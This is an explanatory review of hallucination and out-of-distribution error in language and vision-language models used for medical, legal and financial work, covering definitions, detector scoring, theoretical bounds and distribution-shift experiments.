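# Hallucination and Out-of-Distribution Error in Language and Vision-Language Models Used for High-Stakes Work

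## What hallucination and out-of-distribution error are

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Two well-known failures of these models are hallucination and out-of-distribution error. A model hallucinates when it fluently states something that is false or that the material in front of it does not support. It makes an out-of-distribution error when it gets something wrong because the input differs in kind from the data used to train or test it. The two overlap, but a model can also hallucinate on an ordinary question or answer an unusual one correctly.

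Doctors, lawyers and financial analysts use these models, and mistakes do more harm in their work than in most. The person reading the answer often cannot check it, such as a patient given a reading of her scan or a client given a legal citation. Harm can also occur before anyone checks, because the patient may already have taken the drug or the filing deadline may have passed. Even experts can miss errors. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026), experts examined a system's answers to questions about research papers. The system often attached wrong journal names, authors or identifiers to otherwise valid references. The experts rarely noticed these errors, and then only by chance, as when one of them found a mistake in their own name.

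### How a model produces text

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The software picks one token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, so a 300-token answer takes 300 runs.

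Suppose a draft medical note has reached the words "The patient is allergic to". Many notes continue with "penicillin", so the model may well give that word a high probability, even if this patient's chart mentions no allergy. No step in generating the word looks up the allergy. Developers train the model first on huge amounts of text (pretraining) and then on smaller sets of example answers (fine-tuning), and fine-tuning can teach it to stick to the chart. But the core objective is to predict the next word, and the review *Hallucination to Truth* (2025) points out that this does not guarantee that the word is true.

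A vision-language model takes images as well as text. *Hallucination Detection in Foundation Models for Decision-Making* (2024) describes how this works in PaLM-E, a model for robots. The system converts the image into embeddings, which are lists of numbers of the same kind that the language model uses for text tokens. The model processes these alongside the embeddings of the user's instruction and writes its answer token by token. What a model writes about an X-ray therefore depends on both the image and the patterns it learned from training text about X-rays, and the two can conflict.

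### What counts as a hallucination

The definition above includes both "false" and "not supported" because the word "hallucination" has had two meanings. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the first to machine translation, where researchers used the word for translations that were detached from the source text. Researchers working on summarization then applied it to any part of a summary that the source document did not support, true or not. Later, when users began asking models questions without supplying a document, the word came to mean fluent text that is wrong about the world.

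When a model works from a source, researchers usually distinguish two kinds of hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one adds something that the source cannot confirm. Liu and colleagues illustrate intrinsic hallucination with a news article reporting that a company had quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion and missed analysts' expectations of $2.3 billion. The model's summary gives the correct revenue but says that the company exceeded expectations. To illustrate extrinsic hallucination, Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, imagine a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. That detail may be accurate, but the reference text does not include it.

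An answer can be factually correct and still contradict the text the model was given. If that text gives 2001 as the year Google was founded and the model answers 1998, *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) classes the answer as an intrinsic hallucination, even though 1998 is correct. This is the right rule for a discharge summary, though it may seem pedantic for trivia. If the summary mentions diabetes and the chart does not, the summary is defective whether or not the patient has the disease.

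The same scheme applies to images, with the picture as the source. Liu and colleagues describe HallusionBench, a benchmark whose designers distinguished errors in which the model's learned language patterns override what the image shows from errors in which the model fails to interpret the image.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proposes a third standard for judging hallucination, the model's own training data. Its example is a model whose training data stop in September 2023. Asked about the latest Summer Olympics, the model names Tokyo. After the 2024 Paris games that answer is wrong, but it matches what the model learned, so Bang and colleagues call it a failure of factuality and not a hallucination. The distinction helps somewhat in choosing a fix, since a model with outdated facts needs new ones, while a model that invents facts needs to learn to decline. But it seems the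 wrong place to draw the line for professional work. A superseded dosing guideline is false when a doctor reads it, and she can't check whether it matches the training data.

Other researchers define hallucination much more broadly. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, include "any type of error" a model generates, including biases and failures of common sense. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) formally defines a hallucination as any response outside a set of accepted answers. Two other papers use the term for error rates with different denominators. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) divides the number of wrong answers on a multiple-choice test by the total number of questions, but cautions that this figure does not identify every type of hallucination. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did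 not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer.

These choices change the hallucination rate a good deal, so anyone comparing two published rates has to check which formula each one uses. A model that gets 60 questions out of 100 right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20 has a rate of 20% by the first formula and 50% by the second. Under the definition in *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, its rate is 40%, unless "I don't know" is on the list of accepted answers.

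Liu and colleagues oppose widening the term and write that "we do not call every wrong answer a hallucination". They say a response contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by a stated standard of truth, and that a model that has the facts right but chooses a bad action makes a different kind of mistake. They would mark a claim that nobody can check as unknown, which is stricter than the definition above. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) adds a condition about confidence. It treats "I'm not sure, but maybe" followed by a wrong guess as an expression of uncertainty because it warns the reader, while a confident error gives the reader no cue to check. Kim, Gal and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered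 their survey, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, and four said they had done so in their own work.

Kim and colleagues also classify confident errors by asking the model the same question in about ten other wordings. If the model answers any of them correctly, it had the knowledge in some usable form, and they call the error a semantic illusion. If it answers none correctly and never expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation. The labels depend on how many wordings are tried, since an eleventh might produce the right answer.

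### What counts as out-of-distribution

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it differs in kind from a chosen body of data, called the reference distribution, and in-distribution when it resembles that data. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) express this in terms of probability in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*. Test data are in-distribution when inputs *X* and correct answers *Y* have the same joint distribution, *P*(*X*, *Y*), as in training. A change in that joint distribution is a distribution shift, which has two main forms.

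Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, *P*(*X*), changes, but the probability of each answer for a given input, *P*(*Y*|*X*), stays the same. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on photographs of dogs on grass. It is then shown a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, and the correct label is still "dog." Replacing a hospital's X-ray machine causes the same kind of shift, because the new images look different but show the same diseases.

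Semantic shift occurs when a model is given a kind of case that was absent from its training data. If a classifier trained only to label cats and dogs is given a fox, every label it can choose is wrong. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines semantic shift strictly, as test categories that have no overlap with the training categories. Tamang and colleagues define it more loosely, as any change in *P*(*Y*|*X*), which includes what others call concept shift. The looser definition matters in law. When a legislature shortens a filing deadline, a client's question can be worded exactly as it was last year but have a different right answer, so inspecting the question alone would not reveal the shift. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists new laws, new dialects and new software tools among the shifts that language models face.

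The two forms call for different responses. A good model should still recognize a familiar category when its appearance changes, as with the dog in the raincoat, but it should refer an unfamiliar category, such as the fox, to a person. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) criticised existing benchmarks for leaving out familiar categories in changed appearance or treating them as OOD, when machine learning aims to generalize to such cases. A detector that flags every image from a new X-ray machine is responding to a real change, but its alarms may not help the radiologist.

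### Why the reference distribution needs a name

All this is easy to apply to a classifier trained on 10,000 labelled photographs, but much harder to apply to a model trained on a large part of the web. Lin and colleagues note that the makers of most leading vision-language models do not disclose their training data, so outsiders cannot check whether an image is new to the model. These models also accept any description in words, so there is no fixed list of categories to compare against. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) notes that outsiders also cannot verify that test questions were absent from a closed model's training data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) noted that standard "OOD" test sets might no longer be OOD for models with large-scale pretraining.

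*Contextures* (2025) goes further and argues that the pretraining set is so large that it is very unlikely to lack any given test case. On that view, the only shift left to study is a change in how common each kind of input is. This seems too strong for professional use. A model that finished training last year has not seen a statute passed last month or a scan taken this morning. We usually cannot determine whether it has seen enough similar scans.

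Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model on data they know completely. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, so a typo is out-of-distribution for that model. However, the model has only 25 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while commercial models have billions.

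Most researchers instead measure against a narrower reference. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compares new users' prompts with those in the fine-tuning data. For CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that "in-distribution" now means the categories the user has typed in, regardless of what the model saw in pretraining. A fox is then OOD for a user who listed cats and dogs, although CLIP has almost certainly seen plenty of foxes. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), a passage of 128 words counts as OOD because the in-distribution passages had 10 to 64.

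These choices of reference are all legitimate, but they have little in common. Readers can learn almost nothing from a claim that a model "fails on OOD inputs" unless they know which reference it uses. For a hospital or a law firm, the most practical reference is often the set of cases on which it tested the system, because it has those cases and can compare new ones with them.

Lin and colleagues describe work that labels inputs as OOD when the model gets them wrong and as in-distribution when it gets them right. This practice is best avoided because it makes "OOD inputs cause errors" true by definition and rules out two of the four cases that follow.

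### Four cases

An input can be familiar or unfamiliar, and in either case the output can be right or wrong. In the three imaginary examples that follow, each system's test set is its reference distribution. A hospital tested a vision-language model on X-rays of adults standing upright and uses it to look for collapsed lungs. A law firm tested a model on disputes over service contracts and asks it whether clients can still sue. The governing law in this example allows six years to sue over service contracts and four over sales of goods. An investment firm tested a model on earnings releases that state revenue for a single quarter and asks it whether revenue beat the analysts' forecast.

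| Case | Medical: is a lung collapsed? | Legal: can the client still sue? | Financial: did revenue beat the forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar input, right output | Upright film with a collapsed lung; the model reports it | Service contract, breach five years ago; the model answers yes | $2.1 billion against a forecast of $2.3 billion; the model answers no |
| Familiar input, wrong output | Upright film, healthy lungs; the model describes a collapse | Same contract; the model answers yes and cites a court decision that does not exist | Same release; the model writes that revenue exceeded the forecast |
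| Unfamiliar input, right output | Film of a patient lying down; the model still finds the collapse | Sale of goods, breach five years ago; the model applies the four-year limit and answers no | Release gives only a six-month total; the model subtracts the first quarter and compares correctly |
| Unfamiliar input, wrong output | Patient lying down, lung collapsed; the model puts the film in the routine queue | Sale of goods, breach five years ago; the model applies the six-year limit and sorts the file under "proceed" | The model compares the six-month total with the three-month forecast and puts the company on the "beat" list |

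Every wrong output on a familiar input in this table is a hallucination that occurs without distribution shift. Lin and colleagues note in passing that "not all hallucinations arise from distribution shifts", and mathematical proofs support them. The legal example is the easiest of the three to miss because its conclusion is correct, so a grader who checked only the yes or no would pass it.

Models also often answer unfamiliar inputs correctly. When Suresh and colleagues misspelled three quarters of the words in a set of exam questions, the commercial model GPT-4o mini did worse but still answered more than two thirds correctly. It is unclear how unfamiliar typos are to a model trained on the web. A system that refused every unusual input would withhold many correct answers.

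The errors in the last row need not be hallucinations. The hospital's model misread a scan and the law firm's misapplied a rule, but each put a file in the wrong category without producing a false statement. If the hospital's model had also written "no collapsed lung", the mistake would have been both a hallucination and an out-of-distribution error. Some researchers would not call even the written error a hallucination. The annotation rules of *HalluScore* (2026) reserve "hallucination" for an unsupported real-world fact and call any other incorrect output an error. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* lists misinterpretation of a paper under incorrect answers, separately from hallucinations.

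A wrong output on an unfamiliar input is an out-of-distribution error only if the unfamiliarity caused it. If the hospital's model misses collapsed lungs just as often on upright films, it is simply bad at finding them. To tell the difference, one has to compare its results on both kinds of film, using cases as similar in difficulty as possible.

Omissions fall outside both definitions. Suppose the model writes a report on an ordinary upright film, describes the heart and bones correctly, and leaves out a small nodule in the right lung. The film is a familiar type, and every sentence in the report is true, so there is no hallucination under Liu and colleagues' definition. *HAD* (2025), a taxonomy of hallucinations, does include the omission of key details when it leads to facts being presented incorrectly. This is reasonable when the omission makes the remaining text misleading, as when a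 report says "revenue rose 10%" without mentioning that an acquisition supplied all of the growth. Omissions that don't distort the remaining text are harder to deal with. Checking the report's statements or looking for unusual inputs wouldn't reveal the missing nodule, because the report doesn't mention it and the film is ordinary, yet it may be the worst error for the patient.

### How researchers score a detector

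A detector gives each case a score, and higher scores are more suspicious. The usual measure of a detector's quality is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of bad cases caught against the share of good cases wrongly flagged as the alarm threshold moves from strict to lax. The area under it is the probability that the detector scores a random bad case above a random good one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.0, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

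Say a detector scores three false answers at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four true ones at 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. There are 12 ways to pair a false answer with a true one. The false answer at 0.9 outranks all four true ones, the one at 0.6 outranks three, and the one at 0.3 outranks two. Nine of the 12 pairs are therefore in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. A tied pair would count as half.

The AUROC depends on what counts as a bad case. Suppose a detector scores every unfamiliar input 1 and every familiar input 0. Its AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs is 1.0. If someone uses the same scores to find wrong answers, and the four cases in the table are equally common, the AUROC drops to 0.5, which is no better than chance. If instead half the inputs are unfamiliar, and the model errs on 30% of those and 10% of the familiar ones, the AUROC for wrong answers is about 0.66, and a quarter of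 the errors are on inputs that the detector scored 0.

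## What mathematical proofs establish about the two failures

Proofs show that a language model can hallucinate even when every question resembles its training data. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) assumes ideal conditions in which the training text contains no errors, the world never changes, and the model writes without a prompt. It proves that such a model must still produce falsehoods at a predictable rate if its probabilities match its training text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the proof to models that answer prompts and may reply "I don't know".

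The sharpest results concern arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which nobody can work out from a rule. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to get systematic facts wrong, such as the fact that 572 is less than 120,523.

### From judging statements to writing them

Kalai and colleagues compare writing with an easier task, which they call Is-It-Valid. A classifier reads a plausible statement and decides whether it is valid or an error. Half of the test statements are valid and are sampled in proportion to their frequency in the training text. The other half are errors, picked uniformly at random from all plausible errors.

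Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If there are |E| possible errors, the rule is to accept a statement when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E| and to reject it otherwise. The theorem links the model's mistakes on this test to the mistakes in its own writing:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The term δ measures miscalibration at the threshold as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and those statements' share of the training text.

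The factor of two arises in both ways the rule can fail. First, the rule can accept an error if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model writes an accepted error more than twice as often as it appears in the test. Second, the rule can reject valid statements. Suppose the rejected statements make up 30% of the training text, and so 15% of the test. A calibrated model then puts 30% of its probability on statements below the threshold. At most |V|/|E| of that probability can go to valid statements, which is very little, so nearly all of the 30% goes to errors.

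Suppose the training text never mentions a person's birthday, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects every date, including the right one. It therefore misclassifies the valid half of the test, which makes the misclassification rate 1/2, and δ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's true error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

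The bound is informative only if δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes it small. Suppose we multiply the probability of every accepted statement by the same factor, then rescale all the probabilities so that they sum to one. They show that δ equals the steepness of the training loss as this factor changes. If the loss is not flat, a small change in the factor would improve the model, so training has not yet reached a minimum. This reasoning applies to base models, which have had only pretraining, but companies usually deploy models that have been trained further. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards, so the bound guarantees less about the version that people used.

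None of these results requires an unfamiliar input. In the version of their analysis that includes prompts, Kalai and colleagues assume that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts. They call this assumption unrealistic and expect more errors when it does not hold, but they do not prove that. They list distribution shift as a further cause of error, along with mistakes in the training text, questions that no computer could feasibly solve, and models too weak for the task.

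It can be hard to tell whether a model made an error because the question was unfamiliar or because the model was weak at the task. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. The question may have been unusual for both models, but R1's success suggests that V3's errors were due more to weakness at the task than to unfamiliarity.

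### The singleton rate

To get a number out of the theorem, one has to know how hard it is to judge validity. For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues estimate this by counting. They call a prompt a singleton if it appears exactly once in the training data with an answer other than "I don't know". The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by *N*, the number of training examples. They assume that each question has one correct answer, which nature picks at random from a list and independently of every other question. Then, with probability at least 99%, any training method yields a model for which

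error rate ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question.

Suppose a model trains on 100 million statements about birthdays, and the singleton rate is 20%. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so the second term is 2/364, or 0.55 percentage points. The third is (35 + 110.5)/10,000, or 1.46 points. With δ at zero, the model must err on at least about 18% of prompts. The theorem also shows that some calibrated model errs at a rate of at most sr − sr/(max|E| + 1) + 13/√*N*, where max|E| is the largest number of wrong answers. Here, that is about 20.1%. With only one million statements, the lower bound drops to 7.7% because the estimate is looser, not because the model would do better.

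The idea behind the count goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds and 20 of them belong to species she has seen only once, the chance that her next bird is a new species is about 20%. In the same way, the share of singletons in the training data indicates how often a model will be asked a question whose answer was not in that data. The model errs on these unseen questions because nothing in its training depends on their answers. It need not err on the singletons themselves, since it can memorize them.

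Those unseen questions are in-distribution, so a detector of unusual inputs will probably not flag them. A question about a stranger's birthday, for example, is the same kind of question as one about any of the millions of birthdays in the training text.

It is less clear how much professional work the proofs cover. Kalai and Vempala note that the title of a published article usually appears in many places, such as indexes and the author's CV, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent references. The same is probably true of widely cited court decisions. Kalai and Vempala also find no clear statistical reason for a model to make errors about a document it has been given, since one could check each claim against the text and discard those that fail. So the proofs don't explain why a model would misreport a patient's chart it has been given. They apply much better to questions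 such as who sat on the board of an obscure company in 2011.

### Testing the bound

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact occurred in the training data. Their simplest models were bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained each one on 10,000 film records listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, then used it to generate 10,000 new records. As the share of facts that occurred only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The hallucination rate can rise more slowly than the share of one-time facts without contradicting the theorem, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

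Miao and Kearns then deliberately made the models less calibrated by repeating some of the training examples. Repeating as little as 5% of them reduced hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy. In fine-tuned language models trained on short biographies, the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight configurations. This is good evidence that calibration and hallucination trade off as the theory predicts. But they found that the coefficients varied a good deal with the model and the data, so the formula is not a sound basis for forecasting a commercial system's error rate.

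Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. They say a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. When the training data are all true, a model that hallucinates must innovate. For the converse, they assume that there are at most *K* true statements and that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Each of the |U| unseen statements is then true with probability at most *K*/|U|, so a model that innovates hallucinates with probability at least 1 − *K*/|U|. They call this an "almost characterization" of hallucination.

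They also bound the rate of false statements. For any δ′ between *K*/|U| and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ′, the share of innovative output that is false is at least 1 − *K*/(δ′|U|). If one unseen statement in a million could be true and δ′ is 1%, then with probability at least 99%, at least 99.99% of innovative output is false. This is plainly wrong for real models, which routinely write new and correct sentences. The error comes from the second assumption, because a model that has learned arithmetic or grammar can tell likely truths from likely falsehoods among statements it has never seen. The theorem is best read as a result about facts that follow no pattern.

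Das and Srivastava's own experiment is weak support for any broader claim. They trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that the hallucination rate closely tracked the innovation rate. But the judges, one human panel and four language models, decided only whether each output could pass as a review, which measures whether the text makes sense more than whether it is true.

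### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Despite its title, the 2024 paper rejects the conclusion that every model must hallucinate, as does its successor. Kalai and colleagues' counterexample is a system that answers questions using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This system never errs, but it predicts ordinary text badly, so its δ is large. The calculator also innovates, in Das and Srivastava's sense, whenever it returns a sum that no training text contains, and it can do so without error because arithmetic follows rules.

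*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) takes the opposite view and calls hallucination inevitable for any system that works in an open-ended domain. One of its arguments uses Georg Cantor's diagonalization method. If all possible models and all questions are numbered, the correct answer to each question can be defined as something other than the answer given by the model with the same number. Every model is then wrong on at least one question.

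The argument is valid, but in this form it guarantees only one wrong answer per model, on a question whose correct answer was chosen to differ from the model's. The guarantee also depends on counting "I don't know" as wrong. Kalai and colleagues count that reply as valid, so under their convention a model that gives it has not hallucinated. A hospital needs to know how often a system will err on the cases it actually sees, and diagonalization doesn't provide that rate.

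### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Hallucinations persist even though further training can push a model away from calibration and towards admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. When a correct answer earns one point and both an error and "I don't know" earn zero, guessing has the higher expected score, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

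They propose that each question should state a confidence target *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right then expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points for answering, which is positive exactly when *p* exceeds *t*. The penalty is 1 point at *t* = 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (The paper prints 2 for *t* = 0.75, which seems to be a slip.)

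Suppose a model can correctly answer 70 questions on a 100-question medical exam and can only guess at random on the other 30, each of which has four options. Under ordinary grading, it scores 70 if it leaves those 30 blank and 77.5 on average if it guesses. With a target of 0.75, each guess loses 2 points on average, so guessing on all 30 lowers its score by an average of 60 points.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, makes the same case against accuracy-based evaluation. The mathematics is simple and hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish how much of the hallucination in current models comes from the incentive to guess. OpenAI writes in *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but encourage guessing.

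The argument also applies to models that search the web or a document store, because ordinary grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful. Kalai and colleagues would ideally match the penalty for an error to the harm it does, but they consider this impractical because harm varies with the task and the user. A hospital that uses a model for one well-defined task may find this easier.

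### When a detector of unfamiliar inputs can learn its job

A separate body of theory covers what a detector can learn, rather than the model that writes the answers, starting with detectors of out-of-distribution inputs. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies detectors that train only on in-distribution examples and are then tested on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs in unknown proportions. The paper defines the task as learnable if, as the training set grows, some algorithm's performance gets arbitrarily close to that of the best detector in its class, at a rate that holds for every mixture under consideration.

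Out-of-distribution detection is not learnable without restrictions on the data, because familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Suppose a hospital's reference distribution is chest films of adults, and the unfamiliar films come from teenagers. Some films of 17-year-olds look exactly like films of adults. If one film in a hundred comes from a teenager, the detector should accept the ambiguous films, and if 99 in a hundred do, it should reject them. Its training set contains only adults and is the same in both cases, so it cannot learn which rule to follow.

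Fang and colleagues proved that even when familiar and unfamiliar data do not overlap, detection can be unlearnable with a class of detectors limited in a way that normally makes ordinary classification learnable. Roughly, any finite training set leaves gaps between its examples, and the unfamiliar data could lie in any of them. For standard neural networks and several popular scoring methods, they showed that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition because each pixel takes one of a limited number of values, but there are so many possible images that the guarantee is of little use at realistic sample sizes.

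The more useful positive result assumes a minimum distance between the familiar and unfamiliar data. Under some further conditions, detection is then learnable, and a simple method that measures the distance to the nearest training examples is enough. Fang and colleagues call this far-OOD detection, and an example is telling handwritten digits from photographs of places. When the two kinds of data have similar content or style, the impossibility theorems may apply, and Fang and colleagues leave the theory of such cases open. Many of the shifts that matter in professional work are probably close ones, like the teenagers' films. For the shortened filing deadline, the overlap can even be complete.

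Later work has refined this picture without removing the need for assumptions:

- Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved similar impossibility results for AUROC. That measure does not depend on the proportion of unfamiliar inputs, so changing the measure does not remove the difficulty.
- Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, turned several negative results positive by relaxing the demand for uniform learnability, roughly the demand that one sample size suffice for every case. The drawback is that a user may not know how much data her own case needs.
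- *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026), a study of systems that reconstruct images from indirect measurements, describes general guarantees for OOD detection as still open. Existing ones cover only particular architectures, inputs or classes of problem.

Given these theorems, a vendor who promises to catch every kind of unfamiliar input needs to state what it assumes those inputs look like. The theorems describe the worst case, so they do not show that a given detector will fail at a given hospital.

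### Whether a detector can learn from true statements alone

*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026) points out that the yes-or-no version of OOD detection is a case of learning from positive examples only. A hallucination detector trained only on true statements faces much the same problem. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) asked whether such a detector can succeed in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*.

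Hallucination detection can be modeled as a game. There is a list of possible worlds, each of which makes certain statements true. An adversary secretly picks one world and reveals its true statements one at a time, eventually revealing all of them. The detector may also ask whether the language model would produce a given statement. After each round, the detector guesses whether the model ever produces a false statement. It wins if, from some point on, its guesses are always right.

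Karbasi and colleagues proved that the detector can succeed exactly when the true world can be identified from the same stream of statements. Computer scientists have studied this identification problem since the 1960s and know that it can't be solved for most collections of worlds.

A small legal example shows why. Imagine a court that numbers its decisions 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a model that will cite any number. Either the court stopped at some point, in which case the model's higher citations are fake, or it goes on forever and they are all real. The detector sees only a list of real decisions. If the list keeps repeating decisions 1 to 50, the detector must eventually conclude that the court stopped and the model hallucinates. Then the adversary reveals decision 51 and repeats the trick. If the court in fact never stops, the detector goes on making false accusations forever. (The paper's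 own illustration, in which each world consists of the multiples of one whole number, looks mistaken. The smallest number in the stream eventually gives that world away.)

Labelled errors make detection possible for any countable collection of worlds, provided the detector sees every possible statement correctly labelled as true or false. The detector only has to check whether the model would produce any statement labelled false. This is a demanding requirement, because an expert must eventually label every possible statement. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs in practice and what happens when some labels are wrong.

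Their simplifications mostly favour the detector, giving it unlimited computing power, unlimited time and perfect data, so they argue that the impossibility is likely to hold for real systems too. That seems right for a detector that has only true examples. But real detectors often have more, such as the patient's chart, a database of court decisions or the model's hidden states, and the theorem does not cover those cases.

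The game also differs from the problem a doctor or lawyer faces. The detector must decide whether a model ever hallucinates, while a lawyer wants to know whether a particular citation is real. Kalai and Vempala note that any model that gives every string some probability hallucinates at least occasionally. Karbasi and colleagues suggest a more practical variant, in which the detector only has to decide whether hallucinations exceed a chosen density, but they have not developed it.

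The two sets of results suggest different uses of expert time for someone choosing a detector. Experts can label false answers that a system has already given, and the theory suggests that these labels are valuable. They can also collect examples of unfamiliar inputs, but these cover only the shifts that somebody has thought of, and future shifts may be different.

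## Experiments that change the text a model is given

Researchers have measured how many extra mistakes a real model makes when its input changes, which the proofs do not predict. Some edit a question and compare the model's answers before and after. Others take a model trained on one group's questions and test it on another group's, without changing the wording.

### New months, new users and new regions

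Seegmiller and Preum compared groups of people in a framework they call LENS. They used WildChat, a collection of a million real queries sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024 by people who agreed to share them in return for free access. They kept the English prompts and grouped them by date, region and type of user. They defined user types by how early a person first appeared in the data and how many queries that person sent per day. They then fine-tuned three small open models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on each group's prompts and the OpenAI models' replies. The 27 training sets produced 81 fine-tuned models, which they tested in 192 pairings of old and new data.

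For example, a model trained on prompts from California is compared with one trained from the same base model on prompts from Tokyo. Both answer the same 100 Tokyo prompts, which neither was trained on, and GPT-4o judges which reply is better or calls a tie. The California model's loss rate is the share of these comparisons that it loses. Across all the pairings, the average loss rate was 73%.

This does not mean that accuracy fell by 73%, because both replies could be correct and GPT-4o could simply prefer the rival's layout or level of detail. Even two equally good models would each lose a little over 40% of comparisons if they tied as often as the models in the tests over time.

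The table gives the results for each kind of change. MAUVE measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the new prompts resemble the training prompts. Random samples of WildChat prompts scored 0.96 against each other.

| What changed | Pairings | MAUVE | Lost | Tied | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 16% | 37% |
| Type of user | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 9% | 2% |
| Region | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 9% | 1% |

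Testing on prompts from later months did little harm on average, though the losses tended to grow as the gap between training and testing widened. Testing on a new region or type of user did far more harm. The result for user types is puzzling because prompts from new types of user resembled the training prompts more than prompts from later months did, yet the models lost about twice as often on them. The design of the tests may explain part of this. In the tests over time, the rival model trained on prompts from every month up to the test month, so both models had learned from many of the same months. In the other tests, the two models trained on prompts from separate groups. The 73% average therefore combines two rather different comparisons.

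The reference distribution in LENS is the fine-tuning data. The loss rate does not show whether a model lost because it fabricated something, reasoned badly, refused, or only gave a less useful reply. The 14-billion-parameter model did no better than its 7-billion-parameter relative, but leading commercial models are far larger and have presumably trained on a much wider range of prompts. The results apply most directly to an organization that fine-tunes a small model on one department's questions and then lets other departments use it.

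### Altered exam questions

Even small edits can lower a model's score. When Suresh and colleagues misspelled 5% of the words in a test, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 82.1% to 74.9%, more than half of its total loss when 75% were misspelled. At 5%, GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model, fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, although most of its written reasoning suggested that it had noticed the typos. The reference was clean exam text, and the models' mistakes were wrong multiple-choice answers.

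Reordering the answer options should matter even less, since it doesn't change the medical content. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) describes an anatomy question on which a model correctly chose option B. When the experimenters moved the correct answer to position A, the model still chose B.

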